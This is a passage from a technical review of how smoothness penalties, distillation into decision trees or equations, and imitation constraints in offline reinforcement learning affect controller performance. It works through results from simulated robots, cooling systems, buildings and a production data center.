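Some losses in the same experiments were large. LipsNet++ reduced return on PPO Walker by 33%, from 3510 to 2344. When Ahn and colleagues applied the final CATS penalty at full strength from the start of training, return on SAC Ant fell by 30%, from 3656 to 2572. These tasks have no baseline controller, but they give about one point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps. If the baseline were a robot that stands still and collects 1,000 points, return above this baseline would fall by 46% on Walker and 41% on Ant.

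A gradual increase probably helps because an untrained policy learns to walk by trying large, erratic actions, and a strong early penalty discourages them before any of them succeeds. If the penalty starts near zero, the policy can find a good gait first and smooth it afterwards. The fairest comparison on SAC Ant is with a constant penalty at half strength, which has the same average over training as the ramp. It produced policies about as smooth as those from CATS (0.53 against 0.56), but with a return of 3129 rather than 4251. Since policies of nearly the same smoothness can reach 4251, most of the gap must be training shortfall. CATS also outscored both constant penalties in five of the six walking cases.

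The kind of penalty also affects performance. Ahn and colleagues varied the strength of a temporal penalty, a spatial penalty and LipsNet++ on Hopper and Walker, then compared policies with nearly equal smoothness scores. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but under strong smoothing the temporal penalty preserved substantially more return than the other two methods. It restricts the policy only along the paths the robot follows, whereas the others restrict the policy's reactions to changes in every direction, including changes that call for a sharp response.

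A temporal penalty also makes a policy less sensitive to noise. If two states tend to lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both actions towards the next state's action, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the temporal penalty (before multiplying by λ). When they added noise to the measurements on Hopper and Walker, the advantage of CATS over unsmoothed training grew from 13–16% of return to 23–66% at the highest noise level.

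The advantage was even larger on a physical robot arm. In simulation, smoothed and unsmoothed PPO policies all held the arm within 10 cm of a target. On the real arm, the unsmoothed policy succeeded in 8% of 36 attempts, CAPS in 50% and CATS in 72%. On this measure, smoothing helped only outside the simulator, as expected from the earlier argument about model error.

### Whether the smoothing was free

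CATS shows that a much smoother policy with no visible loss of return often exists, but it is weaker evidence that smoothing does not reduce performance, because of how Ahn and colleagues chose the settings. For each task, they picked the smoothest setting whose mean return was at least the lower end of the unsmoothed policy's 95% confidence interval, or the setting with the highest return if none qualified. This is a sensible way to tune a controller, but it excludes settings with a visible loss wherever it can. The 30% loss on SAC Ant shows how easily a designer can miss a setting that avoids such a loss.

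The comparison with rival methods is also uneven. LipsNet++ had the same tuning budget as CATS, but CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP ran with settings from the ASAP study. With fresh tuning, some of these four might have been much smoother or kept more return.

Some of the unsmoothed policies were weak. Unsmoothed PPO reached a return of only 1411 on Ant, and every smoothing method except L2C2 did much better. Mysore and colleagues had obtained 3735 from unsmoothed PPO on an older version of the same task, which is more than CATS achieved with smoothing. So the doubling of return on PPO Ant mostly reflects better training. Smoothing is unlikely to double the performance of a policy that is already well trained, and might cause a loss that poor training would have hidden.

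The confidence intervals are also wide. On SAC Hopper, mean return was 2656 ± 702 without smoothing and 3046 ± 514 with CATS. If the runs are treated as independent, the difference is 390 ± 870, which is compatible with anything from an 18% loss to a 47% gain. The losses of 33% on PPO Walker and 30% on SAC Ant both exceed their margins of error. The evidence that badly applied smoothing harms performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that well-applied smoothing is harmless.

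### How the cost grows with stronger smoothing

*DAMPER* gives a clearer view of the trade-off because it also tests policies trained with 20 different constant weights on the temporal penalty. At each training step, its own method compares the change in the policy's weights that would raise estimated return with the change that would make the actions smoother. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the smoothing change that would reduce return. It then strengthens what remains if the smoothing would otherwise be too weak to matter.

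With TD3, another common training algorithm, the results on Hopper were:

| Smoothing | Mean return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3604 | 3.061 |
| Smoothest of the 20 constant weights | 3338 | 0.714 |
| DAMPER method | 3078 | 0.240 |
| Same method without conflict removal | 317 | 0.053 |

Cutting the smoothness score by 77% lowered return by 7%, cutting it by 92% lowered return by 15%, and cutting it by 98% left the policy useless. The rows come from different training methods with only five runs each, so they do not trace an exact curve, but their overall shape matches the variance calculations. DAMPER, which was designed to put return first, still lost 7–9% of return on Walker with TD3 and SAC and on Ant with SAC, although it gained on several other tasks.

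A well-chosen constant weight was hard to beat. On Ant with TD3, one of the 20 weights gave both a higher return and a better smoothness score than all five specialized methods that DAMPER used for comparison. For a plant engineer, carefully tuning the weight of a simple penalty may be more useful than using a complicated method with default settings.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found a similar trade-off with L2C2-v2, a revision of L2C2 that concentrates on the least smooth parts of a policy. On Ant, stronger smoothing steadily reduced jitter but also reduced return, which they attribute to the task rewarding speed. The robot still learned to walk at every strength they tried. In a further comparison of three tasks and two algorithms, L2C2-v2 made actions smoother in all six cases and improved performance in five. With smoothing,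 their physical four-legged robot eventually followed speed commands about as accurately as without it and used less energy. After 8,000 of 20,000 training iterations, its tracking had been worse, so anyone evaluating it then would have blamed smoothing for slow learning.

Average performance can also hide losses in the situations that most need fast action. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. Their standard reward penalized both rapid changes in action and effort, such as high torque. Removing both kinds of penalty reduced the failure rate on movements not seen in training from 8.2% to 4.7% in the harder of two test sets. On fast training movements, such as running and jumping, the rate fell from 3.6% to 1.3%. But the actions became far too jerky for a real robot, and because the effort penalties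 were removed too, the whole improvement cannot be attributed to removing the smoothness penalties.

They recovered part of the benefit by moving the smoothness penalty from the reward to the loss. Their Grad-CAPS variant penalizes changes in the rate at which actions change, so the policy can ramp an action steadily without penalty. It failed on 6.6% of the harder movements and was almost as smooth as the standard policy. Some policies still swayed slowly, and a stronger penalty did not stop the swaying, because each step of it is small. In a plant, the equivalent would be a setpoint that drifts up and down over several hours. Operators might find that drift much stranger than rapid flutter, even though it has a good smoothness score.

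### From walking robots to slow plants

Smoothness penalties are also common in simulated process control. For grade changes on a paper machine, *HOFLON* (2025) subtracts from the reward a multiple of the squared change in stock flow, filler flow, steam pressure and machine speed. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) penalizes control changes in a batch process that produces the pigment lutein. Scores that include these penalties do not measure how much product or energy is lost to smoother operation. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports energy benefits from smoother heating and ventilation control, but warns that the loss of performance may not be worthwhile in every application and that each application needs its own penalty weight.

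A learned controller can also be smooth without a smoothness penalty. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for a simulated chemical reactor penalized large valve openings but not changes in them. The learned policy still moved the valve more smoothly than an earlier self-optimizing design, and it earned a higher mean reward (−0.84 versus −0.90). It therefore had much less jitter to remove than the robots did.

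Smoothness penalties may often suppress useful control moves in plants. Mysore and colleagues found that neural policies were more likely to jitter when they could act much faster than the system responds, and that these cases offered the most room for improvement. A robot policy may issue dozens of commands a second, whereas a supervisory plant controller often acts every few minutes and may have to keep a unit running for hours. If fewer of the plant controller's moves are useless, smoothing will start to remove useful ones sooner.

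The disturbances also differ. Once a simulated walking robot starts moving, little besides its own actions pushes it off course, whereas in the temperature example a new disturbance arrives at every step and each correction is useful. Measurement noise, which Ahn and colleagues added, favors smooth policies because they do not react to false readings. But a change in feed composition or outdoor temperature is real, and a controller that responds to it slowly lets the plant drift towards its limits.

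Return in a walking task also has no equivalent of back-off. A robot that sways 15% more may walk just as far, but in the temperature example a 15% larger standard deviation reduced the optimization margin by 11%. The Ant task is closer to a plant running at its limits because it always rewards more speed, and Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that return on Ant fell as smoothing increased.

The lessons about training should transfer to plants better than the percentages do. A plant designer can raise the penalty gradually, prefer a temporal penalty when strong smoothing is necessary, and try several weights before concluding that smoothness caused a poor result. To estimate how smoothing affects operating cost, the designer would need to repeat DAMPER's sweep of weights on a plant model with realistic disturbances. For each weight, the designer would record how much the limited variable fluctuates,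 how close to the limit the setpoint can safely go, and the resulting operating cost.

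## Simulation experiments on distilled and simple policies

A smoothed neural policy still has thousands of weights, and an operator cannot look up what it will do next. An operator can look this up in a short decision tree, equation or operating recipe. Designers can get one by copying a trained neural policy or by searching directly for a good simple policy.

### How distillation works

Suppose a neural policy already runs a simulated cooling tower well, and a designer wants a decision tree that does the same. The simplest approach is behavior cloning. The designer runs the neural policy, records each state and the action it took there, and fits a tree to the records. The fitting program picks the yes-or-no test that best separates the different actions, splits the records into two groups, and repeats this on each group.

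Behavior cloning has a well-known weakness. A good teacher rarely lets the water get too warm, so the records contain few examples of what to do when that happens. The tree copies the teacher imperfectly, its small errors let the water drift to unfamiliar temperatures, and there it makes larger errors. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, corrects this with a loop:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
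2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree and record the states that it visits.
4. Label each new state with the action the teacher would have taken there, and add it to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and return to step 3.

The later trees learn how the teacher would recover from the earlier trees' mistakes. The teacher has to supply actions for thousands of unusual situations, which is easy for a neural network but would exhaust a human operator.

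A short tree cannot copy every action, so it also matters where it makes its errors. VIPER, a 2018 extension of DAgger, gives each recorded state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward expected if the teacher acts from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the total if the plant first takes action a and the teacher acts afterwards. The weight is the expected reward lost by taking the worst possible action in s. If a bad setpoint loses at most 1 point on a mild night and 40 points on a hot afternoon, the fitting program counts one afternoon record as much as 40 night records, and the tree uses more of its branches for hot afternoons. The weight is a rough guide, since the worst action may be one that no reasonable tree would choose.

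In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) treated behavior cloning, DAgger and a weighted version of DAgger as settings of one algorithm, which they used to distill about 40,000 small policies from existing neural teachers. DAgger produced better policies than behavior cloning on simple control problems and simulated robots, and the weighted version did best on Atari video games.

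### Training a simple policy directly

As the four-cell grid showed, direct training can easily miss a good tree. SYMPOL, a method from 2025, adjusts all of a tree's tests and actions together by gradient steps, as in neural network training, instead of building the tree one question at a time. The tests give a yes or no whenever the tree acts, and the program treats them as gradual only when it calculates gradients. Some other methods train a tree with gradual tests and convert them to yes-or-no tests at the end, which changes the policy after training.

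Genetic programming can search for controllers in the form of equations. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) first fits a neural network to recorded plant data to predict how the plant will respond. The program then generates up to 1,000 random equations and scores each one by letting it control this learned model. It keeps high-scoring equations, swaps parts between them and slightly alters their constants. After 1,000 rounds, it returns the best equation found at each level of complexity. Complexity is a weighted count of an equation's parts, where a variable or an addition counts 1 and an if-statement counts 5. An engineer can then see how much each extra term improves performance.

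The restriction can also come from a procedure that the plant already uses. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* keeps the structure of a recipe for making a polymer in batches. The recipe has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, which include how quickly the feed increases, the target reactor temperature and how strongly the PID controller reacts. A small neural network sets these numbers based on the current state of the reactor.

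On 50 simulated batches, the optimized recipes finished more than an hour sooner on average than the manually tuned recipe and never violated a constraint. Of 288 reinforcement learning agents that controlled the feed and cooling directly, only 58 completed all 50 batches. The best of those violated constraints in 1.54% of states and took longer than the manual recipe. MPC with a perfect model of the reactor was fastest, so the recipe structure excludes some faster operation. But the direct agents never found this faster operation and were slower than the manual recipe, so the recipe structure sacrificed no speed compared with them.

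The recipe also helps an operator anticipate the controller. At the start of a phase, the network fixes a feed ramp and a temperature, and the operator can read both before they take effect. With a direct policy, the operator sees only the current move. Even with the recipe, the operator can't see why the network selected a particular ramp.

*Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021) uses a similar arrangement. Genetic programming found equations that adjust the temperature setpoint of an existing PID controller, which Hein and Labisch kept for safety and acceptance. In a simulated reactor, the equations reduced the control error by up to 37% relative to the baseline. Without a neural controller for comparison, this result does not show how much the restriction to equations reduced performance.

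### Cooling a simulated supercomputer

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a teacher policy, a decision tree and a realistic baseline, which allows a more complete calculation. It uses a detailed model of the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One neural policy adjusts the water temperature setpoints of the cooling towers to save power. Another controls the coolant temperature, flow and valves in the server cabinets to keep the processors within their temperature range.

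The baseline uses "trim and respond" logic, following an industry guideline for building controls. While no cabinet requests more cooling, it raises the coolant setpoint by 0.1°C at each step to save energy. When enough cabinets request cooling, it lowers the setpoint by 0.3°C per request. In the main test, the learned policies cut average tower power from 237 to 207 kilowatts and kept the servers within range 96% of the time instead of 77%.

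Naug and colleagues then distilled both policies into trees, with and without VIPER-style weights. The last two rows below are calculated from their scores.

| | Cooling tower | Cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 397.39 | 1721.82 |
| Distilled tree, weighted | 370.19 | 1695.06 |
| Distilled tree, unweighted | 365.46 | 1537.22 |
| Rule-based baseline | 360.17 | 1697.08 |
| Fall in return, weighted tree | 6.8% | 1.6% |
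| Margin loss, weighted tree | 73% | 108% |

Measured against the rule-based baseline, the tower tree loses almost three quarters of the neural policy's gain, and the cabinet tree loses all of it. Naug and colleagues conclude that the trees match the performance of reinforcement learning, which is understandable if one looks only at the fall in return. The cabinet tree has the smaller percentage fall but loses more of the gain, because the neural policy it was distilled from was only 1.5% better than the rules.

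The zero of the reward scale also looks arbitrary here, which makes the percentage falls unreliable. Naug and colleagues define the tower reward as the negative of power consumption, but the reported scores are positive, so they must have been shifted or converted in some way.

The baseline scores come from a different set of runs, which adds some uncertainty. The teachers scored 396.24 and 1726.31 in those runs, close to their scores in the distillation test. Using these figures instead gives margin losses of 72% and 107%. However, the cabinet tree is only 2 points below the baseline, and its teacher's score differs by 4.5 points between the two tests, so saying that the tree and the rules performed equally well would be safer than calling the tree worse.

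The tower result is surprising because the tree copied its teacher closely, reproducing 94% of the variance in the teacher's actions with an average error of 0.12°C. The unweighted tree had a smaller average error, 0.115°C, but a lower reward. Agreement with the teacher is therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance. A tree can be accurate on thousands of easy decisions and still lose most of the margin on the few that matter, which is the problem VIPER's weights address. The weights helped most in the cabinets, where the unweighted tree fell far below the baseline.

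Some of the loss may be avoidable. In the procedure Naug and colleagues describe, all the training states came from runs of the teacher, which leaves out the DAgger steps in which the tree runs and the teacher corrects it. They also had to approximate VIPER's weights because their training algorithm does not estimate Q. Much of the 73% could be training shortfall, in terms of the three-part split described earlier, since a tree with hundreds of leaves should be able to express a better tower policy than this one.

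### Distilled policies that nobody can read

The tower tree has 1,695 nodes, 848 of them leaves, and up to 17 tests between the root and an action. Naug and colleagues fitted two trees for the cabinets. They list 830 nodes and 1,659 leaves for the one that sets coolant temperature and flow. These two figures are almost certainly swapped, because a tree cannot have more leaves than nodes, and a tree of yes-or-no tests with 830 leaves has exactly 1,659 nodes. The valve tree's figures are consistent, at 3,985 nodes and 1,993 leaves, and its longest path has 28 tests.

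An 848-leaf tree is too large to memorize, and Naug and colleagues print only the top of it. The first five or six levels mostly test the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which limits how far a cooling tower can cool water by evaporation, and the temperature of the water leaving the tower. Engineers use the difference between these two temperatures to judge how well a tower is working, so an operator could recognize the policy's general logic without being able to predict a particular setpoint change.

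Reading a policy can mean following one decision or understanding the whole policy. In the tower tree, an operator has to check at most 17 tests to see why the setpoint just rose, but hundreds of leaves to see what the controller might do tonight. Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of difficulty separately by translating every policy into Python code without loops or matrix operations. They use the code's running time to represent the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes to represent the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees are easier to read than neural networks when measured by running time, but a very small neural network can be easier than a tree when measured by size.

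Running time and file size are only proxies for human effort. They broadly agree with user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations, but those studies used classification models and the participants were not plant operators. A control engineer with long experience tuning PID loops might well prefer an equation.

Distillation does not always make a policy smaller. Naug and colleagues also trained large language models to copy the neural policies and explain their actions in words. The best of these students outperformed its teacher but is far larger than the teacher, which has 9,610 parameters. Its written explanations differ from a readable policy because they are not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its decision. In one example, a human expert agreed with the explanation for a higher coolant temperature but noted that it did not explain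 how the controller had divided the coolant between three branches.

A program can check a decision tree that is too large for people to read. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) uses distilled trees to control a building's heating, with 1,199 nodes for Pittsburgh and 3,291 for Tucson. Each leaf covers a definite range of conditions, so a program can test every leaf to see whether the setpoint moves in the right direction when a room is too cold or too warm. The program found 88 faulty nodes in the Tucson tree, all for cold rooms, and corrected them by editing the setpoints. Such a check can rule out some alarming actions, which may help keep a controller switched on, but it does not make the remaining actions familiar to operators.

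### Cases where the simple policy won

An and colleagues also give one of the clearest examples of a tree outperforming a more complex controller. They simulated a five-zone building in January and measured energy savings relative to the building's default rules.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based learner (CLUE) | 129.6 kWh per month | 32.5 kWh per month |
| Distilled tree | 149.6 kWh per month | 71.8 kWh per month |

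If CLUE counts as the unrestricted controller, the margin loss on energy is −15% in Pittsburgh and −121% in Tucson, where a negative loss is an improvement. The study's headline figure of 68.4% more energy saved is roughly the average of these two improvements, and the Tucson improvement is relative to a small starting value. Comfort also improved, by 14.8% on average.

The tree's simplicity probably had little to do with its success. The teacher was a planner that tried 1,000 random sequences of future setpoints in a learned model of the building and picked the best. Because the sequences were random, its choice varied between attempts. In one test at a fixed time and in fixed weather, an earlier planner of this type chose the lowest heating setpoint, 15°C, more than 10% of the time, and the highest, 22°C, about as often. An and colleagues ran the planner repeatedly for each situation and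 trained the tree on the most frequent choice. They credit the tree's success to removing this randomness. A neural network trained on the same choices might have done just as well, so the comparison shows that CLUE poorly represents what complex controllers can achieve.

On the lunar lander task in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, the distilled tree scored 233 and its neural teacher scored 149. A score of 200 usually counts as solving the task, so the teacher had not solved it. The paper suggests that the teacher was overfitted, or too closely adapted to its training experience, and that the tree generalized better.

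Model error explains another group of wins for simple policies. The Industrial Benchmark is a simulator that Siemens researchers designed to be as difficult as real industrial control, with delayed effects, noise and hidden variables. A controller adjusts three inputs to reduce resource consumption and wear. Hein and colleagues trained a neural policy and genetic-programming equations on the same learned model of the benchmark. The neural policy usually scored better on the learned model, but equations with a complexity of 11 or more did better on the benchmark itself. A complexity of 11 is that of a sum of three weighted variables, while the neural policy's complexity was 43,617 on the same scale. Hein and colleagues conclude that the neural policy had learned to exploit errors in the model.

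They also used genetic programming to find equations that imitated the neural policy, as in distillation. These equations performed very badly on the benchmark, even though they came from the same policy class as the successful ones.

A later paper, *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020), applied eight methods to balancing a pole on a cart, all with the same 10,000 recorded steps. Its results make it possible to see how model error changes margin loss. Four of them are below, and lower penalties are better.

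| Controller | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the actual system |
|---|---|---|
| Online planner | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural policy | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Four-term equation | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| Hand-tuned PID | 2.03 | 3.04 |

The planner optimizes every move with the learned model, much as MPC does. It was by far the best controller on that model and the worst of these four on the actual system, which was also a simulator. The equation is a weighted sum of the pole's angle and speed and the cart's position and speed. It has the same form as a textbook linear controller, so a control engineer would recognize it at once.

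With the PID controller as the baseline and the neural policy as the unrestricted controller, the equation's margin loss is 85% on the learned model and −49% on the actual system. Someone who tested only on the learned model would have rejected an equation that outperformed the neural policy on the actual system. The −49% may somewhat overstate the equation's advantage, because it compares one selected equation with the neural policy's average over ten runs. However, the equations from genetic programming averaged 2.71 on the actual system, so the advantage does not depend on this one equation.

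These results support the earlier argument that tests in the training simulator overstate how much a restriction reduces performance, but they do not show that simple policies always handle model error better. The cart-pole equations lost less performance than the neural policy when moved to the actual system, but their penalties still rose by more than a third. LC-Opt tested its trees and neural policies in the simulator used for training, so its margin losses of 73% and 108% do not account for differences in how the policies handle model error. In a real cooling plant, the teacher's performance could fall more than the tree's, which would reduce these losses, or both could fall by about the same amount.

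### Differences between tasks and tree sizes

Kohler and colleagues' collection of policies gives the broadest picture of where simplification preserves performance. It includes linear rules, very small neural networks, and two kinds of decision tree with size settings from 4 to 128 nodes. On classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole or driving an underpowered car up a hill, the distilled policies almost always matched their teachers' performance. On average, they did not match it on simulated MuJoCo walking and swimming robots or on Atari games.

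In this comparison, random actions score 0 and the teacher scores 1. A policy's shortfall from 1 is therefore its margin loss with random actions as the baseline. Because that baseline is weak, the shortfalls look smaller than they would in a plant, where the baseline would be stronger.

No policy class was best on every task. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small neural network on the lunar lander and a tree on the video game Pong. The number of measurements was the best predictor of how quickly the good policies ran. Simple policies could win at Pong, which has 20 measurements, but none could solve the game Seaquest, which has 180.

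The pruning study allowed much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, and found the same divide:

| Task | Neural teacher | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8898 | 5023 |
| Walker | 3917 | 1815 |

The tree's return fell by 44% on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker. If the baseline is again the 1,000 points a robot collects by standing still, the tree lost 72% of the margin above that baseline on Walker. The tree for Swimmer lost nothing. Swimmer has only two joints to control, while HalfCheetah and Walker have six each. Each leaf of a tree holds one fixed action, so a tree needs many leaves to approximate six motor forces that all vary smoothly.

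The pruning method then shrinks these trees. It counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, runs the smaller tree and keeps the change if the reward stays above a floor. On a version of the lunar lander with continuous thrust, where the teacher scored 262, the results were uneven:

| Leaves | Mean return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
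| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

Removing 97% of the leaves lowered return by 13%, and the 32-leaf tree scored higher than one with four times as many leaves. But removing one more leaf appeared to lower the score by 38 points. Individual scores varied around each mean by 91 to 164 points, so much of this unevenness may be due to chance. A designer who picks the best tree from many noisy results will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by rerunning each selected policy on 100 new episodes.

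Pruning rarely visited nodes is risky in a plant. According to the study, some of these nodes are essential for a high reward, so the method checks the reward after each cut. This check can catch a harmful cut only if the test runs include the rare situation that the node handles. A branch that handles a failed pump may look useless in a month of normal operation, even though operators most need the controller to act sensibly when the pump fails.

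Large trees can also contain many branches that add little to performance. In the building study, control performance stopped improving once An and colleagues had about 100 labeled decisions, but the trees kept growing as they added more. A tree fitted to 100 decisions can have at most 100 leaves, while the final trees had 599 and 1,646 leaves. Trees at least 6 to 16 times smaller therefore performed about as well. Designers who don't limit tree size may end up with an unreadable policy that performs no better.

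Where the designer places the branches also affects how much performance is lost. Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared two ways of distilling their heat-pump controller into trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes. The usual method trains a full tree, in which every path has the same length. Their method starts with one test and repeatedly extends the leaf whose actions differ most from the teacher's, so simple situations get short paths. Given enough nodes, these uneven trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size, and they approached it with fewer nodes. The test covered only 14 days and included no conventional controller as a baseline, so the margin loss is unknown. Still, a tree that fits on one page seems adequate for a controller with so few inputs and actions.

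Some plant tasks, such as choosing one of a few power levels from a handful of temperatures, resemble the classic control problems, where a short tree usually loses little performance. Others, such as dividing coolant among several valves, resemble the walking robots. The valve tree in LC-Opt was both the largest and the least faithful to its teacher. Naug and colleagues note that each valve should ideally open in proportion to the heat its servers produce. An equation can express that rule in one line, but a tree needs hundreds of leaves to approximate it in steps. For such tasks, a designer who wants a readable controller should try equations or recipes before accepting the performance loss measured with a tree.

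## Offline and plant studies of controllers held close to past operation

A plant that has run for years has records of what its operators and old controllers did in thousands of situations. A designer can train a new controller on those records and penalize it for departing from the recorded actions. Several teams have used controllers tied to past operation in working plants, so some of the evidence on this restriction comes from real plants as well as simulations.

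### How the imitation weight works

In offline reinforcement learning, each record contains a state s, the action a that somebody took there, the resulting reward and the next state. From these records the program fits a critic, a neural network Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. It then adjusts the policy π towards actions that the critic rates highly, while holding it near the recorded ones. A widely used method called TD3+BC maximizes the average over the records of

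Q(s, π(s)) / Q̄ − w (π(s) − a)²

Here Q̄ is the average size of the critic's estimates, and w is the imitation weight. A very large w makes the policy copy the records, and w = 0 removes the constraint. Papers often put α = 1/w in front of the first term instead, so a larger α means weaker imitation.

Without the constraint, the controller usually performs poorly because the policy shifts toward untried actions whose value the critic overestimates. In simulated driving, *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) reports a collision rate of 87.3% and route completion of 21.6% with an imitation weight of zero. A weight of 0.2 raised route completion to 46.5%, and the best weights lay between 0.1 and 0.4. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) reports that the best weight also varies considerably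 with the task and reward scale.

A policy trained offline with w = 0 is therefore a poor choice for the "unrestricted controller" in the margin-loss formula, and the policy trained with the best-performing weight is a better one. Tightening the constraint beyond that weight, perhaps to make the controller more familiar to operators, reduces performance.

### Good records and mediocre records

The performance lost to a tight constraint depends on how good the recorded actions were. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the recorded actions are not the best ones, a policy trained with any fixed positive imitation weight falls short of the best policy, however long it is trained. The paper illustrates this with a single decision in which the best action is zero but the recorded actions cluster away from zero.

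A one-dimensional version gives the size of the loss. Let the value of action a be −a², let the records sit at distance d from the best action, and leave out the rescaling by Q̄. The policy maximizes −a² − w(a − d)², which gives a = wd/(1 + w). It therefore loses (w/(1 + w))² d² compared with the best action. Copying the records exactly would lose d², so with past operation as the baseline the margin loss is (w/(1 + w))². For d = 2:

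| Imitation weight w | Chosen action | Value lost | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.31 | 83% |

Light imitation loses almost no value here, like light smoothing in the temperature example. The value lost grows with the square of d, the distance between past operation and the optimum. Imitation loses nothing if past operation was already optimal, and doubling the distance quadruples the loss at the same weight. The margin loss, which is the share of the possible improvement given up, does not depend on d because the possible improvement grows in the same proportion. At a plant with excellent operators, an imitation constraint may therefore lose very little money but a large share of the small improvement available.

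Experiments show the same dependence on the quality of the records. In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 39 sets of recorded behavior from simulated tasks. They compared a fixed imitation weight of 0.4 with the weight their tuning method produced for each set. On their scale, random actions score about 0 and an expert policy scores about 100.

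| Tasks | Fixed weight of 0.4 | Weight chosen for each set of records |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 70.3 | 79.3 |
| Ball in a maze | 61.9 | 133.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 28.7 | 64.1 |
| Robot hand | 49.9 | 49.1 |

The maze records contain many poor routes, and there the chosen imitation weights fell below 0.1 and scores more than doubled. The robot-hand records come mostly from narrow expert behavior, and the chosen weights were around 10 on the tasks that Tan and colleagues plotted. Making imitation roughly 25 times as strong changed the average score by less than one point. What appears to be the same fixed setting scored 28.7 on the four-legged maze tasks in this comparison and 35.4 in another, so small differences in these results mean little, but the doubling is far too large to be explained by this variation.

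The timing of the constraint also matters. When Tan and colleagues let its weight vary during training, scores rose again in all four groups, to 82.1, 147.2, 74.5 and 55.7. Their method typically relied on imitation early and loosened it as the critic became more reliable. In CATS, by contrast, the smoothness penalty started near zero and grew. The difference makes sense because a robot in a simulator learns from its early mistakes, while a policy trained offline never sees the results of its own actions and must rely on the critic's estimates. Part of the loss at any fixed weight therefore comes from imperfect training, and a better schedule can recover it.

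Proximal action replacement (PAR), the method proposed alongside the proof, recovers performance in another way. It trains the policy to imitate an action from a slowly updated copy of itself, instead of the recorded action, where the critic favors the copy's action. Averaged over four offline methods on walking robots, PAR added 7.5 points on the records with the most poor actions, 6.8 on intermediate ones and 4.4 on those with the fewest. Much of this gain came from one robot, Hopper. Without it, the gains were 3.6, 2.4 and 1.7 points respectively. A policy trained this way stays close to its own earlier behavior but may drift away from what the operators used to do, so PAR in effect loosens the constraint that keeps the controller recognizable.

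The loss can also appear suddenly as the weight rises. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) tests four weights between 0.0003 and 0.01 on a simulated robot that plays with a ball. It measures empowerment, roughly how much influence the robot's actions have over what happens next, rather than returns. Empowerment stayed roughly flat at the three lower weights and collapsed at the highest. The collapse was worst right at the ball, where the records contained little except dribbling, as expected from the limit on gains derived earlier. A designer who tries only low weights could see no loss and wrongly conclude that a higher one would also be harmless.

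### Cooling a production data center

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran an offline-trained controller for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data center in China during 2024. The 14–21% energy saving mentioned earlier comes from these tests. Each of two server rooms had 10 or 11 air-cooling units, and the controller set the fan speed and cold-water valve of each unit it controlled every five minutes. The baseline was the PID controller built into each unit. They trained the controller only on the plant's own records, covering 15 to 20 months per room, and used no simulator.

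The main measure was the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers:

| | PID | Learned, 4 units | Learned, 6 units | Learned, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.3–4.4% | 3.6–3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Room B | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The PID figures cover only 14 hours over two days in May, while the runs with all units took place in the autumn. A longer comparison in Room B is more convincing. The learned controller ran four units for two weeks, then PID ran them for two weeks, and the learned controller used less energy at every level of server load. Cold-aisle temperatures stayed below their limit throughout.

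The saving is in the electricity used by the air-cooling units. The learned controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some of the load to the chillers. To check, Zhan and colleagues compared water temperature and pump speed before and after the controller took over, and found no noticeable change.

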